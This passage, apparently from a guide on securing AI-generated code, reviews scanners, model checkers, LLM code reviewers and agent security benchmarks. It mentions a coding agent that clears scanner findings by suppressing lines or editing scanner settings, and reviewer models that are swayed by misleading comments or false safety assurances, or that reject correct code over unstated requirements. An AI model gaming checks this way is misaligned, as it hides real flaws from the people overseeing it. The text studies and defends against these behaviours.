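A bounded model checker gives the solver a much fuller description of the program. It translates the code into conditions, including any limits the code sets, and adds the failures to look for, such as a write outside an array. If a caller in the same program restricts *n* to 1,000, the solver applies that limit. A loop can run any number of times, but the description has to be finite, so the checker copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times and examines only what can happen within that bound.

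Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, tried this on 8,918 C++ programs that solve competition problems. Three open models wrote 7,223 of them, and people wrote the rest. The researchers used ESBMC, a bounded model checker, with limits of ten rounds per loop and 60 seconds per program. It reported a violation in 2,058 programs and none in 1,501. The other 60% got no verdict, mostly because ESBMC ran out of time or couldn't read the code.

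ESBMC reports each violation with an input that causes it, but that input may be unrealistic. In one program by the model Gemma, ESBMC found that the expression `n - 1` overflows when *n* is −2,147,483,648. The competition problem rules out negative numbers of items, but the checker was not given that constraint. The program also creates a list of length *n* before the subtraction. A standard C++ library should reject a negative length, so a real run would stop before the overflow.

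ESBMC also misses real errors. Another of Gemma's programs counts the steps in a loop and stores the count in a variable that can't go above 2,147,483,647. For some inputs the loop repeats more times than that and the count overflows, but ESBMC stopped after ten rounds and found no violation. In 99 programs, checks on the running code caught an error where ESBMC had reported none.

Earlier studies used ESBMC to measure how insecure generated code is. Mahmud and colleagues report that it flagged 51.2% of the programs in *The FormAI Dataset* (2023), a collection of 112,000 C programs by GPT-3.5. That collection has no human programs for comparison. In Mahmud and colleagues' own data, which has both kinds, ESBMC flagged 56.9% of the generated programs on which it reached a verdict and 60.1% of the human ones. A large share of the violations were overflows on extreme inputs, which are easy to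 find in any code, human or generated. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the tool, also concludes that the flaws in generated C code resemble those in human code, such as buffer overflows and misused pointers.

Bounded model checking also finds only failures that someone can state as a condition on the program's data. *How secure is AI-generated Code* (2024), which used ESBMC on C programs from several models, warns that the tool isn't suited to finding design flaws. For example, it can't tell that Ana shouldn't see Ben's invoice unless someone adds that condition. The checker also has bugs of its own. *The FormAI Dataset* reports that running ESBMC on its collection of programs exposed seven, which ESBMC's developers then fixed.

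### How much scanners find

A fair comparison of tools needs some programs with known flaws and some with none. *CASTLE* (Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues, 2025) uses 250 small C programs written by security experts, 150 with exactly one vulnerability and 100 with none. The programs cover 25 types of weakness and average 42 lines. The table shows how some of the tools did.

| Tool | Vulnerabilities found, of 150 | False alarms |
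|---|---|---|
| ESBMC (bounded model checker) | 53 | 32 |
| CodeQL | 45 | 49 |
| SonarQube | 43 | 135 |
| GCC's built-in analyzer | 41 | 93 |
| Semgrep Code | 36 | 70 |
| Coverity | 31 | 62 |
| Splint | 23 | 1,027 |
| Cppcheck | 19 | 9 |
| CBMC (bounded model checker) | 18 | 0 |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 13 | 2 |

The best tool found about a third of the flaws, though each program was short enough for a person to read in a few minutes. Tools that raised few false alarms tended to find few flaws. Splint raised about 45 false alarms for every vulnerability it found, and it scored far worse under the study's system than a tool that reported nothing would have. ESBMC and CodeQL were the best pair, mainly because ESBMC is good at finding memory errors and CodeQL also covers flaws such as SQL injection.

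One of the paper's authors, Lucas Cordeiro, also develops ESBMC, though the paper does report the tool's 32 false alarms. The researchers ran the tests in early 2025, using versions of several tools that were already old. Small single-file programs also suit model checkers, which struggle with large ones, and reveal little about how well taint analysis works across files. Still, the results are consistent with other work. Dubniczky and colleagues cite a study by Bennett and others in which ordinary scanners found 11.2% to 26.5% of vulnerabilities. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025) cites another study in which the best available tools missed most of the memory bugs in a benchmark.

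False alarms are common in code from real use as well. In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) ran four scanners on 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code from conversations between programmers and ChatGPT. The scanners flagged 114 files. After checking by hand, the researchers confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 of those files and none in the other 66. They didn't check the unflagged files in the same way, so the number of missed vulnerabilities is unknown. In a later article, *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, they describe sorting the warnings as the study's main bottleneck. Many of the pieces were incomplete, which made it hard to tell whether a warning mattered. Reviewer models can take over some of this sorting.

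A scanner's "false-positive rate" can mean the share of its reports that are wrong or the share of sound changes that it flags. The second figure looks much better for the same tool. *Memoir* cites studies in which the rate often exceeds 50% on real projects, and figures like this usually use the first meaning. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 changes are vulnerable, and a scanner catches 30% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It makes 15 correct reports and about 48 false ones. Its maker can truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of 5%, even though about three quarters of its reports are wrong.

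The number of warnings a scanner gives does not show how many vulnerabilities the code has. In Mahmud and colleagues' study, Cppcheck flagged 45% of the human-written programs and between 34% and 46% of each model's, but most of its warnings concerned code quality, such as unused variables. Program length was a better predictor of whether Cppcheck would flag a program than whether a person or a model had written it.

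### Why no scanner can be perfect

Better engineering can reduce both misses and false alarms, but it can't eliminate both for all programs. Suppose somebody claims to have a scanner that always finishes, finds every vulnerability and never raises a false alarm. A sceptic writes this program:

```python
if scanner_reports_flaw(this_program):
    print("Goodbye")
else:
    run_as_command(request.args["text"])
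```

The program runs the scanner on its own text. If the scanner reports a flaw, the program harmlessly prints a word and stops, so the report is a false alarm. If the scanner reports no flaw, the program runs whatever command a visitor sends, so the scanner has missed a serious vulnerability. The scanner is wrong either way, so a perfect scanner can't exist. Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 to show that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to essentially every question about what programs do.

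Nobody writes programs like this one, and the result sets no minimum for how often a scanner must be wrong about ordinary code. A scanner can be perfect if it handles only a limited class of programs, or if it checks a program's text rather than its behaviour. The search for reordering characters is exact because it only has to look at the characters in the file.

For everything else, the designers have to choose what a tool does when it can't tell whether code is flawed. It can report the code anyway, which causes false alarms, or leave it unreported, which causes misses. It can also give no verdict, as ESBMC does when it runs out of time. CBMC and Splint show how much these choices can differ. A buyer should therefore be suspicious of any product that claims to find every flaw without false alarms, and should ask which of the two errors its makers have accepted.

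### A rule for the invoice function

Although the flaw in the invoice function isn't a hard case in this sense, a standard taint rule misses it because the flaw has nothing to do with where the data goes. The invoice number comes from the web address, so the scanner may mark it as tainted. But Flask has already converted it to a whole number, and `get_or_404` sends it to the database as a value. No outside text becomes part of a command, so the code satisfies the rule.

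Someone could add `get_or_404` to the list of sinks. The scanner would then flag every page that looks up a record by number, including a shop's public product pages, where anyone may see any record. A programmer has to supply the ownership rule. In Semgrep, which lets users write their own patterns, it could look like this:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: invoice-without-owner
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
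    message: Limit invoices to those of the logged-in user.
    patterns:
      - pattern-either:
          - pattern: Invoice.query.get(...)
          - pattern: Invoice.query.get_or_404(...)
          - pattern: Invoice.query.filter_by(...)
      - pattern-not: Invoice.query.filter_by(..., owner_id=current_user.id, ...)
```

The three dots stand for any values. The rule flags every listed way of fetching an invoice, except a search that limits the owner to the logged-in user. It flags the original function but not the repaired one. It also flags the repair that took `owner_id` from the web address, because the exception requires `current_user.id`.

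This pattern rule is the simplest kind of scanning, but it finds a flaw that the deeper methods miss without help. It would also apply to new functions that an agent writes, such as one that produces a PDF of the invoice. But it covers only the ways of fetching an invoice that its author thought of. An agent could load the same record with `db.session.get(Invoice, invoice_id)` or a handwritten SQL query, and the rule would miss it. The rule would also wrongly flag a page for the company's accountants, who are allowed to see all invoices.

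A small change to the program makes the rule more dependable. The programmers can put all access to invoices in one file, with a function that takes a user and an invoice number and checks the owner. The scanner then only has to flag code outside that file that loads an invoice directly, instead of looking for a missing check. People can read the one file carefully, and the exceptions for accountants can go there too.

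### Choosing and configuring a scanner

A project's languages and likely flaws narrow the choice of tools. A web application needs taint analysis that supports its framework and can follow data between files. C code benefits from compiler warnings and a tool like CodeQL. Bounded model checking is worth the effort for a few critical functions, such as one that reads untrusted files, but it is too slow and too often inconclusive to use on the whole codebase.

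A team can test how well a scanner works on its own code, which published comparisons can't show, by collecting vulnerabilities it has already fixed and scanning the code from before and after each fix. A useful scanner flags the old version but not the new one. If it flags both, it probably isn't detecting the flaw itself. Twenty cases are enough to identify a very poor scanner but not to tell which of two decent ones is better. If a scanner finds 6 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 12% to 54%. The collection should also include flaws that people or attackers found, because a collection made up of a scanner's earlier reports will make that scanner look better than it is.

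Configuration can matter as much as the choice of tool. Bennett and others raised the share of vulnerabilities that Semgrep found to 44.7% by adding better rules. In *SAGA* (2026), the researchers' own tool found all 108 vulnerabilities in a set of Python code, with one false alarm, when they supplied it with written definitions of what to look for. They ran the other scanners with default settings, so the comparison is unfair, and a perfect score shouldn't be expected on new code. Still, both results suggest that the standard rules could be much better. A team should at least turn on the extended security rules and add its own sources, sinks and cleaning functions. It can then write a rule for each kind of record that has an owner.

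People stop reading a scanner's reports if most of them are wrong. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* cites research in which developers expected fewer than 20% false positives. Few of the tools in *CASTLE* achieved this. A team can let only the reliable rules block a merge and show the rest as comments. A general warning about `random` should be a comment, but the invoice rule could block merges, since exceptions should be rare and somebody ought to approve them.

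A coding agent that has to clear every finding can repair the code, but it can also add a comment that makes the scanner skip a line, or edit the scanner's settings. A team should require a person to approve any such change, with a written reason. Giving an agent the findings does tend to improve its repairs, though the benefit varies between models. In Surikov's experiment, Haiku 4.5 had 40% fewer findings when given the scanners' reports along with another model's review than when given the review alone. For Sonnet 5, the difference was 4%.

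Finally, someone has to check that the scanner is working. ESBMC at first couldn't read 5,039 of Mahmud and colleagues' 8,918 programs, mostly because of a single line at the top that loads the standard library. ESBMC reported these failures, but a summary that lists only vulnerabilities would have shown nothing for those programs, just as for safe ones. Verdicts can also change with the load on the machine. Two runs with identical settings disagreed on 537 programs because some analyses finished in time on only one of the runs. The team's report should therefore list the files that the scanner skipped or didn't finish analyzing. It also helps to keep a small file with a known vulnerability in the test area of the code base, and to treat any scan that doesn't report it as failed.

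## Asking a language model to review the code

A scanner can't flag the invoice function until someone gives it the rule that invoices belong to particular customers. A language model may apply that rule without being given it, because its training data include text about invoices and who should see them. Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub now offer agents that check code changes for vulnerabilities before they are merged (Yang, Yang et al., 2026, *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*). How much a model finds depends partly on how much of the program it can read.

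### What the model gets to read

The simplest method is to paste one function into a prompt and ask whether it is vulnerable. Most research has used this method, but a single function often doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. If the prompt includes only the invoice function, the model can't determine whether code elsewhere in the program restricts every database query to the current user, so its answer is a guess.

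A reviewer model can also read a whole change, with the new and deleted lines marked. The marks show where to start, but the cause of a flaw may be in unchanged lines. Yang and colleagues give an example from Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, that nobody could diagnose from the changed lines alone. After one change, part of the program interpreted a table's number under one numbering scheme, while an existing caller still sent it under another, so the program could use the wrong table.

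An agent with access to the repository can search for a function's callers and open other files. For the invoice function, it can look up how the program defines `Invoice`, while a model given only that function has to guess. But an agent takes longer and costs more, and the comments and documents it reads may be wrong.

### The paired test

If a test contains only vulnerable code, a model can get a perfect score by answering "vulnerable" every time. A paired test prevents this by giving the model a vulnerable function and, separately, the repaired version of it. The model gets credit only if it flags the first and clears the second, so a model that flags everything gets no pair right.

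Ding and others introduced this test with PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ functions from real security fixes. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) applied it to 68 models in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. The table shows results for four of those models on 1,000 pairs, with two imaginary reviewers for comparison.

| Reviewer | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Both wrong |
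|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 53% | 18% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 44% | 24% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 53% | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 82% | 5% | 2% |
| Flags everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Flipping a coin would get as many pairs right as the best of these models, but it would also get a quarter of them backwards, which the larger models rarely do. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of backwards pairs from the share of correct ones. The difference is 22 percentage points for Grok 4.3, 16 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 9 for GPT-5.2. For 37 of the 68 models, it is too small to distinguish from zero.

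The most common score in this field, F1, hides the problem. It combines the share of flaws that a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that are correct. When half the functions are vulnerable, a reviewer that flags everything finds 100% of the flaws, and 50% of its reports are correct:

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

GPT-5.2 also scored 0.67. Across the six sets of pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk used, F1 closely followed how often a model flagged both functions in a pair and had almost no relation to how many pairs the model got right. A buyer who sees only an F1 score can't tell whether a model can distinguish flawed code from safe code or just flags most code.

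There has been little progress on this test. GPT-4 got 13% of PrimeVul's pairs right in 2024, and the seven commercial and large open models in the new study got between 7% and 18%. One system reportedly got 64%. It uses several agents and starts by writing down how the code should behave. A human reviewer can do something similar by listing, before opening the code, what nobody should be able to do. The result is plausible given this approach, but it comes from one paper.

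Despite the low scores, models may have some ability to tell the two versions apart. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on open models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. When the two versions were almost equal in length, the classifier typically picked the vulnerable one in 78% of pairs. The written verdicts of six of those models did little better than chance, even by this easier measure. However, the classifier mostly responded to code that a repair adds. Where the repair had removed code, its accuracy fell to about 55%, so it may have learned little more than that repaired functions contain extra checks.

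The test is also harsh in that some functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, and a model can't judge those pairs without seeing the callers. Nobody has measured how well people would do on the same pairs. The results give good reason to distrust verdicts on isolated functions, but they don't show how well an agent with access to the whole repository would do.

Specialised models are a possible remedy. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) tested six general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on single functions in C, Java and Python. The models wrongly flagged between 10% and 50% of the secure functions. A model specialised for security wrongly flagged 9.7%, and Dahiya and colleagues argue for building more like it. But none of the seven open models with extra security training in Cichoń and Dmitruk's study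 did noticeably better than guessing. Security training evidently isn't enough by itself, so a specialised model needs a paired test like any other.

### How the wording of the request matters

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models judged the same code when the text around it changed. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and five open models. In one comparison, only the task changed. On C and C++ code, all eight found more flaws when told to identify violations of secure coding guidelines than when told to verify that the code followed them. The average difference was 20 percentage points.

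Models told to look for violations also raised more false alarms. With that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 17 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions, but also 23 points more of the repaired ones. The wording made models more likely to flag code without making them better at telling vulnerable code from repaired code. It may still be worth using for a first pass if someone checks the results.

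Two other prompts described what was at stake. When the prompt stated that recognizing safe code keeps development running smoothly, the share of flaws the models found was about 25 percentage points lower on average than with a neutral prompt. Warning that a missed flaw could lead to a breach made almost no difference. A team should therefore keep delivery pressure out of its review prompt, even if it wants fewer false alarms.

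Statements about who wrote the code, or what an earlier scan had found, also changed the models' verdicts, though not always in the expected direction. The models saw only short pieces of code and had to explain each verdict in ten words or fewer, which left them little room to reason. These effects may be larger or smaller for agents that can investigate.

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) found that the description attached to a change can also bias a reviewer model's security judgement. Thornton, however, tested eight models with code comments arguing that the code was safe and found no significant overall effect on detection. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) points out that the same study still recorded 28 individual flaws that models missed because of the comments.

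An average can hide such cases. In Shahriar and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate was nearly the same with either of two author descriptions, but the model found 12 flaws only with the first description and 15 only with the second. The newest models may well resist misleading text better than older ones on average, but a team can't know whether its own code change is an exception. The team can easily have the model read the code before it reads anyone's opinion of it.

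### When the model trusts a scanner

Many teams give a scanner's results to a reviewer model to sort. The model can remove most of the false alarms, but it may also discard real vulnerabilities. Liu and Gao (2026) asked in *Trusting the Tool* whether models notice when the scanner is wrong.

The researchers wrote an analysis program that produces notes on a C or C++ function. For each risky operation, such as reading from an array, a note lists the checks that protect it and anything the function fails to guarantee. They then had models judge functions from PrimeVul's pairs under six conditions. In the first four, the models got no notes, all the true notes, only the true notes about the code that the repair had changed, or only true notes about other code. In the fifth, they got a false assurance that the missing check was there, and in the sixth, a false alarm that a repaired function still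 lacked its check. In both of these last conditions, the code given to the model contradicted the note.

The whole study covered 916 pairs and eleven model configurations from four Chinese companies, and collected 16,572 judgements. It did not test every model under every condition. It mainly compared false notes with true notes about the same operations, so any difference came from whether the notes were true, not from their presence.

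Giving a model all of the true notes raised its accuracy by only 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. False assurances had a larger effect, and it was harmful. Deepseek-chat recognized 75% of 83 vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. Liu and Gao then wrote down their prediction and tested seven more models. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points, with the largest drops in GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3.

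False alarms didn't significantly lower any model's accuracy, and sometimes they raised it. Deepseek-chat correctly cleared 67% of repaired functions with true notes and 79% with false alarms. Its answers suggest this is because it checked the false alarms against the code. It usually went to the line where a check was supposedly missing, found the check and dismissed the note. If the note was a false assurance that a check was present, the model often just repeated it. By a simple count of phrases, it disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

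False assurances may be harder to disprove than false alarms, because the model has to establish that something isn't there, but that explains only part of the difference. When Liu and Gao prompted deepseek-chat in a separate request to check each claim against the code, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The model could usually detect a false assurance, but it seldom checked for one unless prompted.

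The researchers tried several remedies, including instructions in the review prompt. The best instruction presented each assurance as a claim to verify. It raised detection by 18 points on the functions they had used to choose it, but on new functions the gain was 7 points and no longer significant. Anyone who tunes a review prompt on a few dozen examples should probably test it again on new ones.

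Having the model check each note against the code in a separate request worked better. The reviewer then received the confirmed notes and a list of those the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, and did not lower it when the notes were true. For a second model, qwen-plus, the gain was 6 points and could have been chance. In earlier trials with deepseek-chat, showing the reviewer the contradicted notes helped more than leaving them out.

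In the checking step, deepseek-chat rejected 45% of the true warnings but only 2% of the true claims that code was safe. A team can use the step to test claims of safety, but it shouldn't let the step delete a scanner's warnings.

Liu and Gao invented the false notes, and real scanners make different mistakes. They tested the models on one function at a time, mostly without extended reasoning, and included none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A coding agent's summary or a comment above the function can contain the same kind of assurance as a scanner's note, such as "only the owner can open an invoice". It seems sensible to check these in the same way, although the experiment didn't cover them.

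### Objections to correct code

Reviewer models also reject correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), five models judged whether short programs met their written requirements. Each task had a correct program and a faulty one. In the largest set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 184 correct programs (36%) when it only had to answer yes or no, and 451 (88%) when it also had to explain any problem and fix it. With the added instructions, the number of faulty programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none.

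Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash became stricter too, but by much less, and Mistral's model rejected correct code less often when it had to explain its judgment without offering a fix. The effect varies a lot between models, and all five are old by now. But a team that asks for explanations and fixes, as nearly every team does, should expect some of the reported problems not to exist.

Nearly half of the mistaken rejections were for faulty logic, often without an example of an input that would fail. Another 14% were for breaking a requirement that nobody had stated. That is clearly an error when testing whether code meets its specification, but a security reviewer might need to look for unstated requirements. The request for the invoice function, for example, never mentioned that customers may see only their own invoices. Telling a model to stick to the stated requirements would reduce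 its false alarms but could also make it miss this flaw. It is better to let the model propose rules, have a person decide which apply, and require an example of how the code breaks them.

### What current agents find

Yang and colleagues built the most realistic test of these agents, SecPRBench. They took vulnerabilities that nine large open-source projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL, had fixed between January 2025 and June 2026, and traced each one to the change that introduced it. For most of the 265 cases, they confirmed the origin by checking that the same input made the program fail after the change, but not before it or after the repair.

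Each agent received the change, its commit message and the repository, but no project history or web access. It got credit only if it correctly explained how the flaw worked, so flagging the right line wasn't enough. The last row of the table is for GPT-5.6 Sol running inside Codex Security, OpenAI's security review tool.

| Agent | Flaws found, of 265 | Estimated cost per change | Minutes per change |
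|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 (78%) | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 202 (76%) | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 (75%) | $4.99 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 (74%) | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 (59%) | $0.83 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 148 (56%) | $0.74 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 147 (55%) | $0.02 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 (32%) | $3.33 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex Security | 126 (48%) | $3.74 | 7.3 |

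These results are impressive because people had merged every one of these changes into heavily used software. The differences among the top four agents are small enough to be due to chance, so price and speed are better reasons to choose between them. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged all the answers, which could have favoured it. A second judge agreed with 97% of its verdicts, though it was also an Anthropic model.

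In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but explained it wrongly. One nine-line change to curl, a widely used download tool, left the program holding a reference to memory that it would later release. All eight agents commented on the file. Four reported that the program never released the memory, and the three GPT agents described a logic bug. Such a report can still help by directing a person to the right file. But a programmer who trusts the explanation may repair the wrong thing, and releasing memory earlier to fix a supposed leak could make this flaw worse.

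The agents found nearly three quarters of the memory errors on average, but only about half of the logic errors. They found about 70% of the flaws whose cause was in one file, but under 40% of those whose cause was spread over five or more. The invoice flaw is a logic error in a single small file, but the results can't be applied to it directly because all nine projects are written in C, C++ or Rust and none is an ordinary web application.

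Some flaws are evidently hard for every current model, so adding more agents has limited benefit. Three of the leading agents together found about nine in ten flaws, but all eight together still missed 23. If their mistakes had been independent, the chance of all eight missing any given flaw would have been about 1 in 5,000, and together they would probably have found every flaw.

Newer models improve on older ones. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. Livshits warns that code that withstands today's models may not withstand next year's. Attackers can run the newer models too, so a team should occasionally review its most sensitive code again, even if nobody has changed it.

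The specialised tools had opposite effects. Codex Security found fewer flaws than OpenAI's general coding tool did with the same model, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code, a published framework for security reviews, raised Claude Opus 5.5's detection rate by 7.7 percentage points on the changes it finished reviewing, at about ten times the typical cost. With the framework, Claude found all ten flaws that involved timing, while no agent without it found more than six. It also found six of the flaws that all eight agents had missed, but in each case the report listed more than a dozen findings.

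Whether those trade-offs are worthwhile depends on the number of false alarms, which SecPRBench doesn't measure. Codex Security may have suppressed many false reports along with the correct ones. The researchers also gave the agents a repaired version of each change, and no agent got credit for reporting the flaw that the repair had removed. That doesn't mean they passed a paired test, because the judge could credit a finding only if the flaw was still there. After the repair, Grok 4.6 reported 4% fewer problems, Claude Opus 5.5 13% fewer and GPT-5.6 Sol 31% fewer. Most of the remaining reports named a file that had contained the flaw. Some may describe other real problems, since nobody had checked that the repaired code had no other flaws.

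The AI companies' own success counts also leave out the flaws that the models missed and the false reports that somebody had to sort through. Shahriar and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, 14 of them of high severity. Google's Big Sleep agent found one in the database SQLite in 2024, before the affected version was released. Dahiya and colleagues report over 100 in public GitHub projects. These totals do show that models can find flaws that people have overlooked in well-tested software.

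A score of 78% on SecPRBench is consistent with one of 25% on the paired test. The SecPRBench agents were newer and could explore the whole program. The 78% also counts only changes that contained a flaw, so false alarms couldn't lower it. In everyday use, most changes have no flaw, and false alarms can outnumber correct reports, as they do with scanners.

### A procedure for using a reviewer model

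The evidence supports some of the following steps better than others, and nobody in these studies tested the whole sequence.

A developer can start by giving the model the change, the repository and the original request, but not the agent's summary of what it did. The model can learn from the request what the feature is for without reading claims about the result. The developer can then ask how someone could misuse the change, rather than asking the model to confirm that the code is secure. Comments inside the code are harder to withhold. Liu and Gao cite a study in which removing comments that the model couldn't verify worked better than telling it to distrust them, so it may be worth running one review on a copy without comments.

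Reviewers should show the model the summary and the scanner's results after it has given its first verdict, then ask it to reconsider. In one of Liu and Gao's trials, accurate notes measurably helped only in this order, though they didn't repeat that trial on new functions. The order did little against false assurances, so each claim that something is safe should go into a separate request, where the model has to quote the line that proves it. Codex Security similarly treats text in the repository as data and drops a finding only on evidence from the source code.

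There is a reasonable but indirect case for reviewing code with a different model from the one that wrote it. A second model finds some flaws that the first one misses, and it is less likely to share the assumption that led to the mistake. A model's review of its own code is still useful, since Blain and Noiseux found that models often recognize flaws in their own code when asked. None of these studies directly compared self-review with review by a second model.

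It helps to run the review more than once, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a single run has a 60% chance of finding a certain flaw and a 20% chance of raising a certain false alarm. If the runs are independent, three of them have a 94% chance of finding the flaw at least once, but also a 49% chance of raising the false alarm at least once. Keeping only findings that appear in at least two runs lowers the chance of the false alarm to 10%, but the chance of catching the flaw falls to 65%, barely above the 60% for a single run. For a risky change, keeping every finding and then checking it makes more sense. Three runs of Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $1.30 at the price in the table. Repetition won't help with a flaw that the model gets wrong every time.

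Reviewers can check a model's objection by requiring a reproduction, meaning a specific request or input that shows the problem. This rules out most invented objections, because they won't produce a real failure. The reproduction should fail on the changed code and succeed after the repair, the standard Yang and colleagues used for most of their cases. Some real flaws are hard to reproduce, especially those that depend on timing, so a person should look at a report that lacks a reproduction before anyone closes it.

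A team can also run its own paired test. It can reuse the old vulnerabilities it tests scanners with, taking the code from before and after each fix. The model should have to explain each flaw, and the team should count the pairs the model gets right. Old fixes may be in a public model's training data, so recent fixes from private code make a fairer test.

### The invoice function under review

For the invoice function, the reviewer model gets the repository, the five new lines and the request "let customers open an invoice by its number". The instruction could read: "Find any way a person could use this change to see or do something they should not. For each, name the line responsible and give a request that demonstrates it."

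A good answer identifies the line with `get_or_404` and, as a careful human reviewer would, shows how Ana can log in and open Ben's invoice.

The model might also suggest replacing easily guessed invoice numbers with long random ones. That would make Ben's invoice harder to find, but anyone who got its address could still open it because the check would still be missing. The model might suggest limiting repeated requests too, but a person has to decide whether the company wants that.

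Next, the model reads the coding agent's summary. If the summary includes the claim that only the owner can open an invoice, the model gets a separate request to find the line that enforces this. If the program has a central filter on its queries, the model should be able to quote it, and a person can confirm that it applies to this page. If the model can't quote such a line, the finding stands, however confidently the summary is worded.

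After the agent submits a repair, the same model reviews the new version without seeing the earlier report. It should no longer report an ownership flaw if the query compares `owner_id` with `current_user.id`. If it still does, its first report was probably a generic warning that it gives for any page that fetches records by number. The faulty repair that takes `owner_id` from the web address is a harder test. If the model approves that repair, it has detected that a check exists but has not examined who controls the value.

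## Running the code to expose a flaw

A tester can confirm the invoice flaw by logging in as Ana and requesting Ben's invoice. Running the code this way gives firmer evidence than reading or scanning it, but only about the inputs tested, and functional tests mostly use inputs that should work. Kadam had current agents add features to existing projects, and on about four in ten tasks the agents wrote code that worked but was insecure.

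### Benchmarks that attack the finished code

Three benchmarks measure this gap by running generated code against attacks or security tests. In *BaxBench* (Vero and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the server side of a web application from scratch. The 392 tasks cover 28 applications, each in 14 web frameworks. Functional tests check that the program works, and then exploits written by security experts attack it while it runs. The exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs written by models from early 2025. The true share of vulnerable programs could be higher, because a program can have a flaw that none of the exploits targets.

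Most coding agents work on programs that already exist. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on such programs with a benchmark called SusVibes. It contains 186 cases from open-source Python projects in which programmers wrote a vulnerable feature and later fixed it. For each case, the researchers took the version before the fix, had one agent delete the feature, and had another write a request describing only what the feature should do. The agent being tested then had to write the feature again, in projects averaging 236,000 lines. The researchers chose only fixes that had added or changed tests, and used those tests to check the agent's code for security flaws.

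SWE-agent, an agent framework, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code in 57% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure in only 11.8%. About 79% of its working solutions failed the security tests, even though the prompt included a general reminder to consider security. Naming the weakness to avoid raised the secure share only to 15.1%.

One of the solutions was insecure because it returned the right answer too quickly. The task was to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a web framework. Checking a password is slow by design. The agent's function returned immediately for an account with no usable password, while the secure version does the slow check anyway. An attacker who times the responses can find out which usernames exist (CWE-208). A test that checks only the answer can't detect this flaw.

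Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SecureVibeBench*, object that programmers often introduced the vulnerability long before the version that SusVibes uses. Their 105 tasks, all in C and C++, start the agent at the point in a project's history where a programmer first introduced the vulnerability. They began with 4,993 known vulnerabilities and kept only cases in which a stored input made the program fail after the programmer's change but not before it. An agent's solution must give the same results as the human version on the project's tests, not fail on the stored input, and cause no new warnings from Semgrep. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, met all three requirements in 25 of the 105 tasks (23.8%).

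That score could be too low, because some of the Semgrep warnings may be false alarms. It could also be too high, because the stored input was made for the human programmer's code, and a similar flaw in the agent's code might appear only with a slightly different input.

### Current scores and their defects

Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* introduced a public leaderboard of newer agents tested on SusVibes. Endor Labs sells security software, so it has an interest in the results, but when it repeated four of the original runs, its figures were mostly within a few percentage points of the paper's. The scores below come from Compagna's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026). The last column can be calculated from the other two.

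| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Working solutions that fail on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |

This is real progress since Claude 4 Sonnet, although more than half of the working solutions still fail. The order of the top three means little because the lead is small and each agent tried each task only once. The published percentages fit a total of 179 counted tasks, so Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by six tasks. The later of the two articles lists Fable 5.1 at 36.9% instead of 37.4%, a difference of one task.

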